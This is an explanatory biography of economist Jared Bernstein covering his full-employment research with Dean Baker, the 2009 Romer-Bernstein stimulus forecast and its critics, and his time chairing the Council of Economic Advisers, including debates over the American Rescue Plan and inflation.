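# Jared Bernstein: his career and economic views, from the Economic Policy Institute to the Council of Economic Advisers

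## Training, think-tank research and the case for full employment

Jared Bernstein (born 1955) is an American economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, the three-member White House body that gives the president economic analysis, from July 2023 until Joe Biden left office in January 2025. Before that, he spent most of his career at two left-leaning Washington think tanks, the Economic Policy Institute and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, where he wrote about wages, poverty and inequality. He argued most often that ordinary workers get real raises when unemployment is very low, and seldom otherwise.

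His main posts:

- 1992–1995: economist, Economic Policy Institute
- 1995–1996: deputy chief economist, US Department of Labor
- 1996–2008: senior economist and director of the Living Standards Program, Economic Policy Institute
- 2009–2011: chief economist to Vice President Biden
- 2011–2020: senior fellow, Center on Budget and Policy Priorities
- 2021–2023: member, Council of Economic Advisers
- 2023–2025: chair, Council of Economic Advisers

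He now holds fellowships at Stanford and at the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-aligned think tank, according to The Hamilton Project's *Jared Bernstein*.

### Training

Bernstein studied double bass at the Manhattan School of Music for his bachelor's degree. He then took a master's in social work at Hunter College and went on to Columbia University for a doctorate in social welfare. None of the three degrees is in economics. He told the Columbia University School of Social Work's *CUSSW Alumni Newsletter* (1999) that he pursued the doctorate because he "wanted to intercede in the policy process" and needed the technical tools and the credentials to get in.

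Bernstein's 1994 dissertation, *The Determinants of the AFDC Caseload*, examined why the welfare rolls grow and shrink. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main federal cash program for poor families until 1996. The subtitle, "a time-series cross-sectional approach", refers to following a set of places over several years and using the differences among them to identify causes. He later used the same kind of data to estimate how unemployment affects pay.

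Sources differ on Bernstein's doctorate. Some list a DSW (Doctor of Social Work), while Columbia's newsletter, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *Jared Bernstein* and the biography printed with his 2018 policy paper list a PhD. PhD is probably right because Columbia granted the degree, but its newsletter also puts him in the class of 1988, which is hard to reconcile with a 1994 dissertation.

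### Think-tank work and books

The Economic Policy Institute studies the economy from the standpoint of low- and middle-income workers. Its flagship publication was *The State of Working America*, a compendium of statistics it had published since 1988, and Bernstein coauthored nine editions. *The State of Working America 2002-03* opens with family income, broken down by generation and family type, and addresses the counter-argument that taxes explain the disappointing trend. Its *Introduction and Executive Summary* lists further chapters on poverty, differences among the states, and how American incomes and working hours compare with those of other rich countries. The title of the family income chapter, "Full employment reverses historic stagnation", already states the thesis of his later work.

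Bernstein told the Brookings Institution (2018) that inflation-adjusted wages for production and nonsupervisory workers, about 80 percent of the workforce, had risen by 0.2 percent a year since 1973. That compounds to about 9 percent over 45 years.

He also wrote for general readers. In *All Together Now* (2006), he divided American economic politics into two attitudes, "we're in this together" and "you're on your own". He argued that the second had left households to bear the risks of globalization and health costs alone, and he wanted the country to pool those risks again. *Crunch* (2008), a layman's guide to the economy, centers on why so many people feel squeezed while the economy is growing. Bernstein's answer is inequality, because overall growth is a poor guide to how much a typical family gains.

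In May 2011, after two years in the White House, Bernstein joined the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which works on government budgets and programs for poor families. There he wrote *The Reconnection Agenda* (2015), about how to make ordinary living standards rise with growth again. Full employment was a large part of his answer. He told Fortune (2016) that the lack of it may be the most important reason pay had stalled, because with weak unions and cheap labor abroad, most workers have few other sources of leverage. During these years the center also ran a Full Employment Project and commissioned research on who gains from tight labor markets.

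Bernstein first made that case at book length in *The Benefits of Full Employment* (2003), written with Dean Baker, an economist at another Washington think tank, the Center for Economic and Policy Research. The two returned to the subject ten years later in *Getting Back to Full Employment*.

### How low unemployment is supposed to raise pay

In a labor market with slack, where many people are unemployed or work fewer hours than they want, an employer can fill a vacancy at the going wage and easily replace anyone who asks for a raise. When demand (total spending on goods and services) rises, firms need more workers and fewer people apply for each job, so employers have to outbid one another to hire or keep staff. Workers then gain bargaining power, the ability to get better pay or conditions because employers cannot easily replace them, without a union or a new law.

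The lowest-paid workers should gain most from full employment. Specialists in scarce occupations have bargaining power in almost any year, but cashiers have it only when employers are short of applicants. Employers also become less choosy. Baker and Bernstein collected examples from the late 1990s, when suburban firms chartered buses to bring in workers from the inner cities, companies around Atlanta hired people with less experience than usual and trained them, and firms in Omaha offered child care and even elder care.

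Baker and Bernstein (2013), in *Getting Back to Full Employment*, defined full employment as the point beyond which extra demand only raises prices and creates no more jobs. At that point, everyone who wants work has it, for the hours they want, except people between jobs and people without the necessary skills. Economists usually try to estimate this limit as the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), the lowest unemployment rate at which inflation holds steady. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does Congress's economic forecasting, put it at 5.5 percent in 2013.

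In *Getting Back to Full Employment*, a brief drawn from the book, Baker and Bernstein (2014) took the CBO's series at face value and calculated that unemployment was above the NAIRU in 31 percent of quarters from 1949 to 1979 and in 70 percent from 1980 to 2013. The later share is still 64 percent if the count stops in 2007, so the Great Recession does not account for the change.

They did not much trust the number, though. In the same brief they cited research whose 95 percent confidence interval for the NAIRU ran from below 4 percent to above 8, a range too wide to be much use in setting interest rates. So they compared the harm from erring in each direction. On the CBO estimates they used, holding unemployment a full point below the NAIRU for a year would add about 0.3 points to inflation, compared with 0.5 in older research. Erring the other way would keep about two million people out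 of work and hold down pay for many more. They also noted that officials who believe in a low NAIRU soon find out if they are wrong, while those who believe in a high one raise interest rates before unemployment can fall far enough to disprove it.

The late 1990s came close to an experiment in how far unemployment could fall without raising inflation. Most economists then put the NAIRU near 6 percent, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, doubled its interest rate from 3 to 6 percent between February 1994 and February 1995 to keep unemployment from falling below that level. In the summer of 1995 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, saw no inflation and cut rates. Unemployment kept falling, to an average of 4.0 percent in 2000. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.3 percent in 1998 and 2.4 percent in 2000. The income of low-income families grew by almost 20 percent over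 the 1990s recovery, a dollar gain twice that of the 1980s recovery, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Book Reveals the Critical Importance of Low Unemployment for Working Families* (2003), the press release for the first Baker and Bernstein book.

### The estimates, and a misplaced decimal

In the 2013 book, Baker and Bernstein estimated the relationship in three ways. They compared yearly changes in family income with the gap between unemployment and the NAIRU from 1949 to 2011, and hours worked with unemployment from 1975 to 2011. For hourly pay, they compared wages in each state and the District of Columbia with the local unemployment rate a year earlier, using data from 1979 to 2011.

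| Change in unemployment | Outcome | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point closer to full employment | Real family income | +2.2% | +1.4% | +0.7% |
| 10 percent lower (5% to 4.5%) | Annual hours worked | +2.4% | +1.2% | +0.5% |
| 10 percent lower (5% to 4.5%) | Real hourly wage | about +1% | about +0.4% | none |

The wage figures in the table differ from those in Baker and Bernstein's text, which overstates the effect tenfold. Their equation relates the logarithm of the wage to the logarithm of the unemployment rate, so its coefficient is a ratio of percentages. For workers at the 20th percentile (who earn more than 20 percent of workers and less than the rest), the coefficient is 0.098, which means that 10 percent lower unemployment goes with pay about 1 percent higher, a rise from $10 to about $10.10. Baker and Bernstein read it as 10 percent, "say from $10 to $11". Elsewhere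 in the same chapter, they correctly converted a coefficient of 0.737 on the employment rate into a raise of about 7 percent for 10 percent more employment. They also made the tenfold overstatement in a 2014 article, the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *Full Employment*.

Bernstein's later work is consistent with the smaller number. In *The Importance of Strong Labor Demand*, a paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2018) examined the 1990s boom. Unemployment fell from 7.5 percent in 1992 to 4 percent in 2000, while real pay rose 10 percent at the 20th percentile and 4 percent at the median. He linked about 70 percent of each rise to the fall in unemployment. Read properly, the 2013 coefficients predict gains of roughly 6 and 3 percent, close to his estimates. The other reading would imply a raise of at least 45 percent for the low-paid. The pattern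 therefore holds after the correction, but the effect is much smaller. Cutting unemployment almost in half over eight years raised low-wage workers' hourly pay by about 6 or 7 percent.

Extra work probably raised the poorest households' incomes more than higher hourly pay did. Between 1996 and 2000, annual hours rose 17 percent in the poorest fifth of households and 1 percent in the richest. Baker and Bernstein acknowledged that some of the increase came from the 1996 welfare reform, which pushed single parents toward jobs, but replied that the jobs had to exist for parents to take them. In the 2018 paper, Bernstein also simulated the recovery from the Great Recession without its improvement in employment, keeping hourly wages as they actually were, and found that real median household income would have stagnated or fallen. This is a little awkward for a theory about pay, because most of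 the recovery in family income came from people working more. He granted that working more hours at flat wages left families with less time.

These results are all correlations. The state comparisons control for fixed differences among states, and the 2013 version also controls for shocks that hit the whole country in a given year. Neither control accounts for a local boom that makes workers more productive and raises both hiring and pay.

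Bernstein used this evidence to propose policies for the years between recessions, when Congress usually loses interest in jobs. He proposed a Full Employment Fund, starting at under $10 billion a year, that would pay for subsidized jobs and switch on automatically when underemployment (which counts part-timers who want full-time work) was high or rising fast. His precedent was an emergency welfare fund that 39 states used after the 2008 crash to place about 250,000 low-income people in jobs, for $1.3 billion. He also wanted the Federal Reserve to set up a year-long commission on whether its 2 percent inflation target was too low.

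### What the critics say

Suppose the true NAIRU is 5 percent and the government holds unemployment at 4 percent. Employers bid up wages faster than productivity (output per hour) grows, so each unit costs more to make and firms raise prices to protect their margins. Workers find that last year's raise bought less than they expected and ask for a bigger one. Inflation rises from 2 percent to 3, then to 4 or 5, and has to keep rising for unemployment to stay at 4 percent. Workers get no lasting gain in real wages, and eventually the central bank has to cause a recession to stop inflation from rising further.

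That recession would fall hardest on the people the policy was meant to help. Aaronson, Daly and colleagues (2019) note in *Okun Revisited* that when white unemployment rises by one percentage point, Black and Hispanic unemployment rises on average by well over one. This fits Bernstein's own finding that disadvantaged workers gain most in a boom, since they would also have the most to lose if it ended badly.

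Bernstein conceded parts of this. He wrote in 2018 that policymakers in the late 1970s overestimated how much the economy could produce, and got damaging inflation and unemployment together. He and Baker also admitted that the weak link between unemployment and inflation has a drawback. Letting unemployment fall too low raises inflation less than it used to, but if inflation does take hold, a given rise in unemployment also does less to bring it down. Their comparison of the harms therefore depends on catching the mistake early.

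The other criticism is that tight labor markets can shift the division of income for a while, but lasting raises have to come from better skills and higher productivity. The late 1990s cannot settle this, because productivity was also growing fast, at almost 3 percent a year in the decade from 1995. The institute credited both that growth and low unemployment in its 2003 release. After 2008, several officials, most prominently Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve Bank, argued that much of the new unemployment was structural, meaning that the jobless lacked the skills employers wanted and more spending would not change that.

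Baker and Bernstein answered that if skills were really in short supply, pay would jump in large occupations, firms would work their existing staff longer hours, and vacancies would climb relative to the number of unemployed. For 2011 and 2012 they found no major occupation or industry with rapidly rising wages and no unusual lengthening of the workweek. Vacancies had risen a little, but only relative to the number of people out of work for more than six months, which looks more like employers avoiding the long-term unemployed than a general lack of skills. Kocherlakota changed his mind in the summer of 2012.

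### The late 2010s as a test

In 2013 a 4 percent unemployment rate was hypothetical. By the autumn of 2018 unemployment had touched 3.7 percent, the lowest since 1969 and nearly two points below the CBO's earlier estimate of the lowest sustainable rate. Earlier that year some economists had urged the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates faster, before the economy overheated. The Economic Policy Institute's *The importance of locking in full employment for the long haul* described this view and rejected it. The economy did not overheat. In July 2019 Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chairman, told Congress that "to call something hot, you need to see some heat". Aaronson (2021) later opened a talk, *Does running a hot economy benefit disadvantaged workers and reduce inequality?*, with that remark. For these years, Baker and Bernstein were right about inflation where the standard estimates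 were wrong.

In a *Washington Post* op-ed mainly about automation, Bernstein and Baker (2019) reported that real weekly pay had risen 1.5 percent a year at the median over the previous four years and 2.8 percent a year at the 10th percentile. This fits their prediction that low unemployment raises pay most for the lowest-paid workers. But they noted that minimum-wage increases in many states and cities had also raised pay at the bottom, and they did not try to separate the two causes. The figures therefore don't show how much of the faster growth at the bottom came from low unemployment.

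Baker's fuller tabulation, in the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *Low Unemployment*, covers full-time workers from late 2014 to late 2018. Real weekly earnings rose 10.1 percent at the 10th percentile and 5.6 percent at the median. They also rose 8.8 percent at the 90th, even though the 2013 estimates had shown no effect of unemployment there, so both low-paid and high-paid workers gained on the middle. Part of the gain at every level came from a drop in oil prices, which held inflation near zero in 2015. The earnings gap between men and women widened at the bottom and the middle.

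Other wage data are less favorable. The Economic Policy Institute's *Does America’s monopoly problem mean that high-pressure labor markets can’t boost wages?* reported the somewhat surprising result that real average hourly wages did not grow between June 2017 and June 2018, with unemployment at 4.0 percent. Higher energy prices were partly responsible. The institute's *What is the state of U.S. wages?* reported that from 2018 to 2019 the hourly wage fell 0.7 percent at the 10th percentile and rose 4.5 percent at the 95th. Survey data for a single year are noisy, so neither finding should be given too much weight. Still, both come from Bernstein's former employer, which shared his view of full employment and had no reason to play down the gains.

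The timing of wage growth since 1979 fits Bernstein's case for full employment very well. The Economic Policy Institute puts growth in the real median hourly wage at −0.1 percent a year from 1979 to 1996, 2.0 percent from 1996 to 2001, zero from 2001 to 2014 and 1.4 percent from 2014 to 2019. An analysis in Common Dreams (2020) found that nearly all the wage growth of the bottom 90 percent since 1979 fell in two periods of low unemployment covering 11 of the 40 years. It also found that the top tenth of earners still increased its share at everyone else's expense between 2007 and 2019. Low unemployment seems to be a good guide to when most workers get raises, but the evidence that it reduces inequality is weaker, at least for a few good years at the end of a long slump.

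The evidence from the period is also mixed for the critics. In Baker's tables, pay rose 5.3 percent over the four years for the median worker with only a high school diploma and fell 0.2 percent for the median worker with only a bachelor's degree. Those who blamed a lack of skills would have expected graduates' pay to rise fastest. The evidence fits the productivity argument better. Unemployment was lower in 2018 and 2019 than in 2000, yet the median raise was smaller, at 1.4 percent a year compared with 2.0, and productivity growth had dropped from almost 3 percent a year to just over 1.

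The lowest-paid workers saw their strongest wage gains after the pandemic, when unemployment stayed at or below 4 percent for more than two years. In *Full Employment*, Baker compares 2023 with 2019 to avoid the distortion in 2020, when many low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. Between 2019 and 2023, real wages rose 13.2 percent at the 10th percentile, 2.9 percent at the 30th and 3.9 percent at the median, while prices rose much faster than in the 2010s.

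## Chief economist to Vice President Biden: the 2009 stimulus forecast

In December 2008 Vice President-elect Biden appointed Bernstein to a new post in his office, chief economist and economic policy adviser, according to The American Presidency Project's *Vice President-Elect Biden Announces Chief Economist and Economic Policy Advisor* (2008). Press coverage focused mostly on his politics. A *Wall Street Journal* blog post, quoted in Dollars & Sense's *Jared Bernstein to Be Top VP Econ Advisor* (2008), placed him "clearly to the left of the centrist advisers" Obama had announced so far, and The American Prospect called him the most liberal member of the economic team. He came from a think tank with union funding and had argued for years that low unemployment raises pay. Salon's *Labor gets a voice in Washington* (2008) welcomed the appointment on those grounds but questioned how much influence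 the new post would have in its subheading, "Backwater or beachhead?"

Bernstein also became executive director of the Middle Class Task Force, a group of cabinet secretaries and White House officials chaired by Biden. It held public meetings around the country and drew up proposals on child care costs, student loan payments and retirement saving. Obama included several of them in his 2011 budget. Bernstein's best-known work of these years, the stimulus forecast, dates from before Obama took office.

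### The arithmetic of 3,675,000 jobs

Obama wanted a stimulus (extra government spending or tax cuts meant to raise demand in a slump) that would save or create at least 3 million jobs by the end of 2010. On January 10, 2009, Bernstein and Christina Romer, the Berkeley economist Obama had chosen to chair the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), published a short report on whether a package of slightly over $775 billion would meet that goal.

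Bernstein and Christina Romer needed a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the package, and a set of multipliers. A multiplier is the change in GDP produced by one dollar of government spending or tax cuts. It can be larger than one because people spend the same money again. The government pays a road builder, the builder's workers spend part of their wages in shops, and the shops' staff spend part of theirs. If everyone spent half of each extra dollar, a dollar of government purchases would add $1 + $0.50 + $0.25 and so on, approaching $2. A dollar of tax cuts would add only $1, because households would save half of it and spend the rest.

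Romer and Bernstein averaged the multipliers from the Federal Reserve's main model and from a private forecasting firm. In their table, a permanent rise in government purchases worth 1 percent of GDP raises GDP by 1.05 percent in the first quarter and by 1.57 percent after two years. A tax cut of the same size has no effect at first and raises GDP by 0.99 percent after two years. For aid to state governments, they assumed that 60 cents of each dollar would prevent spending cuts and 30 cents would prevent tax increases, which gives a two-year multiplier of 0.6 × 1.57 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 1.24. For all these estimates, they assumed that the Federal Reserve would leave interest rates unchanged. Normally it would raise them as spending picked up, which would cancel part of the effect, but its rate was already close to zero and looked likely to stay there.

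Romer and Bernstein expected GDP in the last quarter of 2010 to be $11,770 billion without the package and $12,203 billion with it, in 2000 dollars, a difference of $433 billion, or 3.7 percent. They then applied a rule of thumb that 1 percent more GDP means about 1 million more jobs, and estimated that the package would add 3,675,000 jobs.

They forecast unemployment of 7.0 percent at the end of 2010 with the plan and 8.8 percent without it. In the text, they gave a range of 3.3 to 4.1 million jobs, warned of "significant margins of error", and mentioned in an endnote that some private forecasters expected unemployment as high as 11 percent if the government did nothing. Their chart showed none of this uncertainty. It had one line for unemployment with the plan and one without, and the line with the plan never went above 8 percent.

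### Baseline or multipliers?

Obama signed the Recovery Act on February 17, 2009, at an estimated cost of $787 billion. Unemployment was already above 8 percent that month. It reached 10 percent in October and still averaged 9.5 percent in the last quarter of 2010, 2.5 points above the forecast.

Either the economy was in worse shape than Romer and Bernstein thought (a baseline error) or the act did less than they thought (a multiplier error). The missed forecast can't settle which, because any assumed effect of the act fits the outcome once the baseline is adjusted to match:

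| Assumed effect of the act on unemployment, late 2010 | Implied rate without the act | Error in the 8.8% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 points, as forecast | 11.3% | 2.5 points |
| −0.9 points | 10.4% | 1.6 points |
| None | 9.5% | 0.7 points |

John Taylor, a Stanford economist and one of the act's most persistent critics, made the same point in *Fiscal Stimulus Programs During the Great Recession* (2018). He imagined two economists who see output fall by 1 after a stimulus of 2, and who can both claim to have been right. One believes the multiplier is 1.5 and concludes that output would have fallen by 4 without the stimulus, while the other believes it is zero and concludes that output would have fallen by 1 anyway.

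Bad multipliers cannot be the whole explanation, though, unless the act destroyed jobs. The bottom row of the table shows that even if the act had no effect, the baseline was still too optimistic by 0.7 points.

The timing also suggests a large baseline error. Romer (2010), in *Not My Father's Recession*, pointed out that unemployment was 9.5 percent by June 2009, before the act could have done much. She added that firms had cut far more jobs than the fall in output would normally imply. This is a good explanation of the early miss, but it isn't evidence that the multipliers were right.

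Official statistics were slow to show how bad the recession was. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2008, released after the forecast, showed GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 percent. *The Economic Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2014) gives the rate as 8.3 percent. In December 2008, the Blue Chip panel of private forecasters expected GDP to shrink at a 4.1 percent rate that quarter and unemployment to reach 7.7 percent by the following spring, when it was actually 9.3 percent.

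The Federal Reserve's staff were even more optimistic. In mid-December they expected unemployment to peak at 8.2 percent, apparently assuming a stimulus of only about $300 billion. Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic* (2014) estimates that with the full Recovery Act, the staff's forecast would have peaked at about 6.7 percent, which makes 8 percent look pessimistic for its time. The CBO was less hopeful, expecting unemployment to average 9.0 percent in 2010 without a stimulus, slightly worse than Romer and Bernstein's baseline. Paul Krugman called their forecast too optimistic on the day it appeared. Brookings' *Faulty Economic Forecasts or Faulty Policy Evaluation?* (2009) describes surprise that winter at how mild a recession the administration and the Federal Reserve expected after a severe financial crisis.

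### The critics

House Republicans compared the forecast with what happened. The House Ways and Means Committee's *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010) counted 2.7 million jobs lost since the act became law, which left employment more than 6.5 million below the forecast for the end of 2010. Construction, which Romer and Bernstein had expected to grow especially fast, had lost more than a tenth of its jobs. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, and the gap had not closed a year later. But the comparison has the same baseline problem, because payrolls at the end of 2010 were about 130 million, well below the 133.9 million that Romer and Bernstein had expected without a stimulus.

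Lawrence Lindsey, a former economic adviser to George W. Bush, had a better argument. He accepted that Romer and Bernstein had started from too low an unemployment rate and corrected for it. The New Republic's *Can You Measure The Stimulus?* quotes him describing how he kept the shape of their forecast but raised the starting point from 7.5 percent to 8.2, the actual average for the first quarter of 2009, and then to 9.3, the average for the second. Unemployment was higher than even the corrected forecasts. Raising the whole forecast by 1.8 points, for example, turns the 7.0 percent predicted for late 2010 into 8.8, still below the actual 9.5. Lindsey concluded that the act had "basically brought no relief" (quoted by Econlib, 2010).

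Lindsey corrected the starting unemployment rate but not how fast it was rising. An economy that has already lost far more jobs than expected is probably also heading for a deeper slump, and by March 2009 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was forecasting US unemployment of 10.3 percent for 2010. The New Republic also cited a CBO forecast that included the stimulus and put the peak at 9.4 percent. The magazine called that "almost exactly what happened", but unemployment peaked at 10 percent. This gives Lindsey's argument some support, because forecasters who knew about both the bad spring and the stimulus could still be too optimistic.

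The most serious challenge was to the report's multipliers. Soon after the report came out, Taylor, John Cogan, Tobias Cwik and Volker Wieland questioned its estimates, and they later simulated the enacted law in a model built by the economists Frank Smets and Raf Wouters. Households and firms in that model expect most of the government's purchases to come later and taxes to rise eventually to pay for them, so households spend less now. Private investment also falls, and the multiplier is below one from the start.

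Taylor (2010), in *Perspectives on the U.S. Economy*, told the House Budget Committee that most evaluations of the act had the answer "built-in" because economists whose models had predicted a large effect reran them and found one. He cited an International Monetary Fund model in which extra purchases worth 1 percent of GDP raised GDP by at most 0.7 percent, less than half of Romer and Bernstein's figure. He also cited an estimate by Robert Barro of Harvard that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

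Much of this dispute depends on interest rates. Multipliers should be larger when the central bank does not raise rates in response, and the Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero for years, as Romer and Bernstein had assumed. This supports their case but does not fully answer Taylor, who reported that four of five other forward-looking models gave results similar to his even with rates near zero for two years.

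Taylor also looked at the data without a model. Household income jumped when the 2008 tax rebates went out and again when the Recovery Act's payments arrived in 2009, but consumer spending barely moved either time. Romer (2011), in *What Do We Know About the Effects of Fiscal Policy?*, replied that house prices were collapsing in 2008, so spending might have fallen without the rebates. She had good evidence that the rebates raised spending. The Treasury sent the 2008 checks out over several months, in an order set by the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers, which is effectively random. Families spent about $495 more in the month their check came than similar families still waiting for theirs. This comparison is much stronger evidence than national totals, though it covers the 2008 rebates and not the Recovery Act.

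### What the Recovery Act did

Taylor's complaint about built-in answers applies to several of the official estimates. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Estimates of Job Creation from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2009) applied Romer and Bernstein's multipliers to the enacted law and got 3.5 million jobs for late 2010, so it updated the forecast rather than testing it. The CEA's 2014 review used similar multipliers, 1.5 for public investment and 0.8 for individual tax cuts. Private forecasters such as Goldman Sachs and Moody's Economy.com also used models of this kind to estimate that the act would raise 2010 GDP by 2.0 to 3.4 percent.

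The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* (2014) used the same method but allowed for the disagreement by using a range of multipliers. For federal purchases, these ran from 0.5, which is close to the critics' view, to 2.5. Its estimate for late 2010 therefore ranges from 600,000 to 3.5 million extra people in work, and Romer and Bernstein's forecast is just above the top of that range. The CBO also warned that data from after 2009 are of little help in measuring the act's effect, because nobody can observe how the economy would have performed without it.

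Comparisons among states do not rely on the disputed multipliers. The act raised the federal share of costs for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, by 6.2 percentage points in every state. This gave more money to states that had spent heavily on Medicaid before the recession, whether or not the recession hit them hard. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and three colleagues found that employment grew faster in the states that got more of this money, at a cost of about $26,000 for each job lasting a year. Daniel Wilson of the San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank studied a broader set of programs and found a cost of about $125,000 per job. The CEA's own rule was $92,000 of government spending per job.

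| Estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romer and Bernstein, January 2009 | Multipliers | GDP +3.7% and 3.7 million jobs, late 2010 |
| CEA, 2014 | Similar multipliers | GDP +2 to 2.5%, late 2009 to mid-2011 |
| CBO, 2014 | Wide range of multipliers | GDP +0.6 to 3.5%, late 2010 |
| Wilson | Comparison of states | About 3 million jobs by March 2011 |

The state studies also have weaknesses. Money spent in Ohio may create jobs in Michigan, which a comparison of the two would miss. The comparison also misses anything that affects all states alike, such as the expectation of higher federal taxes, which is central to Taylor's argument. Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers*, put the cross-state multiplier at 1.8 and inferred from it a national multiplier of 1.7 or more when the central bank does not respond, slightly above Romer and Bernstein's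 1.57. He was on the CEA's staff under Romer when he and his colleagues began the Medicaid study, so that study was not fully independent, but Wilson's was done elsewhere and also found a large effect.

The act probably raised employment by two or three million at its peak, and the forecast erred more on the baseline than on the act's impact. Still, Romer was too generous in 2010 when she called the estimates of that impact "quite accurate". The CEA's 2014 estimate of the effect on GDP is only about two-thirds of the original forecast, even though it comes from similar multipliers. This is partly because it leaves out a routine tax adjustment that made up $69 billion of the act.

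### Bernstein's list of mistakes

In 2013, two years after leaving the White House, Bernstein defended the Recovery Act in an article for a London School of Economics blog and listed what he thought the administration and Congress had got wrong.

He began with early austerity. The federal deficit fell from 10 percent of GDP in 2009 to 4 percent in 2013, the largest four-year decline since 1950, while the economy was still weak. Congress passed another $674 billion of support through 2012, so the stimulus did not simply end in 2010. But state and local governments were cutting jobs throughout, and the CBO estimated that automatic federal spending cuts took 0.6 percentage points off growth in 2013. Bernstein linked the turn to austerity to premature optimism, saying that officials who wanted to move on to deficit reduction were too quick to see "green shoots" of recovery.

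He also thought too much of the act, about a third, had gone to tax cuts, which people can save or use to pay off debt. The evidence on its main tax credit for workers, worth up to $800 a year for a couple, supports him. He and Romer had forecast 505,000 jobs from it, assuming households would treat the two-year credit as permanent. In a survey that Romer described in 2011, only 13 percent of people planned to spend the money, and most either did not know about the cut or thought they had not received one. Tax cuts were faster, however. Paychecks rose by April 2009, while Romer and Bernstein had expected most of the jobs from infrastructure and energy projects to come in 2010 and 2011.

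His last regret was that the administration had explained the act badly. He doubted anyone could have done much better, though, because things kept getting worse after it passed, only more slowly, and "things coulda been worse" is not a winning message. He did not include the unemployment forecast among the mistakes. Romer had addressed the forecast more directly in 2010. She did not regret the report, which had helped persuade Congress to pass a large package, but said that if she were doing it again she would play down the two unemployment lines and emphasize the act's estimated effect.

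## The Council of Economic Advisers, 2021–2025: the Rescue Plan and inflation

Bernstein returned to the White House on January 20, 2021, as one of the three members of the Council of Economic Advisers. The president appoints two of them directly, while the chair needs the Senate's approval. The members advise the president rather than run programs. According to the Council of Economic Advisers (2024), they send the president memos on new economic data, take part in administration policy debates, and help the Treasury and the budget office produce the forecasts behind the president's budget.

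### Confirmation as chair

Biden nominated Bernstein as chair on February 14, 2023, to succeed Cecilia Rouse, who was returning to Princeton. Senators had usually let presidents choose their own economist. They confirmed Rouse 95 to 4 and Donald Trump's nominee, Kevin Hassett, 81 to 16, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Jared Bernstein* (2023). The Banking Committee approved Bernstein 12 to 11, and the full Senate confirmed him 50 to 49 on June 13. Reuters' *US Senate confirms Bernstein as top White House economist* reported that Joe Manchin was the only Democrat to vote no, and that Vice President Harris did not have to break a tie because one Republican was absent.

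The Republicans' main complaint was inflation. Tim Scott, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said Americans probably knew Bernstein best for repeatedly calling it "transitory". Scott also objected to his support for guaranteed jobs, a carbon tax and more spending, according to the committee's *Scott Expresses Concern over Nominees for Top Economic and Housing Roles* (2023). The Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt* (2023) reports that when Britt pressed him on "transitory", Bernstein called the word "correct" but "too ambiguous". This was a weak defense, since a word that can mean three months or three years is not much use as a forecast. Manchin objected that Bernstein would not embrace "necessary federal budget cuts", a position that contrasts somewhat with what Bernstein now writes about the debt.

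Seven economists who had led the council under Republican presidents supported Bernstein. In their letter, Bernanke and Boskin (2023) and the five others wrote that they had often disagreed with him but that he sought out people with different views. They also credited him with helping to originate Opportunity Zones, the tax breaks for investing in poor areas that became part of Trump's 2017 tax law.

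### The Economic Reports

As chair, Bernstein issued two annual Economic Reports of the President. The first chapter of the 2024 report, "The Benefits of Full Employment", has the same title as his 2003 book with Dean Baker and examines how low unemployment helps workers whom weak labor markets leave behind. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The 2024 Economic Report of the President* (2024) lists other chapters on the aging population, the housing shortage, trade, clean energy and artificial intelligence. The council's *The 2025 Economic Report of the President* (2025) describes a review of Biden's four years, followed by chapters on remote work, international taxes, health insurance, carbon emissions, foreign investment and schools.

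Much of this is about supply, such as how to get more houses, clean power and teachers. The reports don't support critics' later accusation that Biden's economists thought only about demand, although writing about housing supply is much easier than increasing it.

### Furman's case against the Rescue Plan

Congress passed the American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion pandemic stimulus, in March 2021. It had already approved $2.2 trillion of relief in March 2020 and $900 billion that December. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and former International Monetary Fund chief economist Olivier Blanchard put the Rescue Plan at roughly 8 percent of a year's GDP, compared with slightly more than 5 percent for the 2009 Recovery Act. Together, the three pandemic packages were about four and a half times the size of the Recovery Act. Inflation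 rose from about 2 percent to a peak of about 9 percent in 2022.

Jason Furman (2025) argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Post-Neoliberal Delusion* that the Rescue Plan was about three times too large. The criticism came from Bernstein's own side, since Furman, a Harvard economist, had chaired the CEA under Obama. At the end of 2020, GDP was 3 percent below pre-pandemic forecasts, and Furman calculated that $650 billion would have closed the gap. His figure implies a multiplier of about 1, close to the one Romer and Bernstein had used for tax cuts in 2009, so it did not depend on unusual assumptions.

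Households were also in better shape than the size of the package suggested. They had $1.5 trillion of extra savings from 2020, and unemployment was near 6 percent and falling. Pay per person was about 2 percent below its earlier trend. Closing that gap would have taken less than $100 billion, but the plan set aside about $900 billion for households. State and local governments received around $500 billion, although their revenue had already recovered.

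In Furman's account, that money led households to spend more, but the economy could not produce much more, so prices rose. Shortages determined which prices rose first. With less extra cash and earlier interest rate increases, he argues, people who paid more for cars would have had less to spend on services, and overall inflation would have risen much less.

Furman attributed even the ships waiting outside American ports to strong demand, though many people took them as proof of broken supply chains. The ports were handling 19 percent more cargo than before the pandemic because Americans were buying nearly 30 percent more durable goods. He accepted that the war in Ukraine and supply problems had raised some prices, but he did not think they could explain core inflation of nearly 7 percent.

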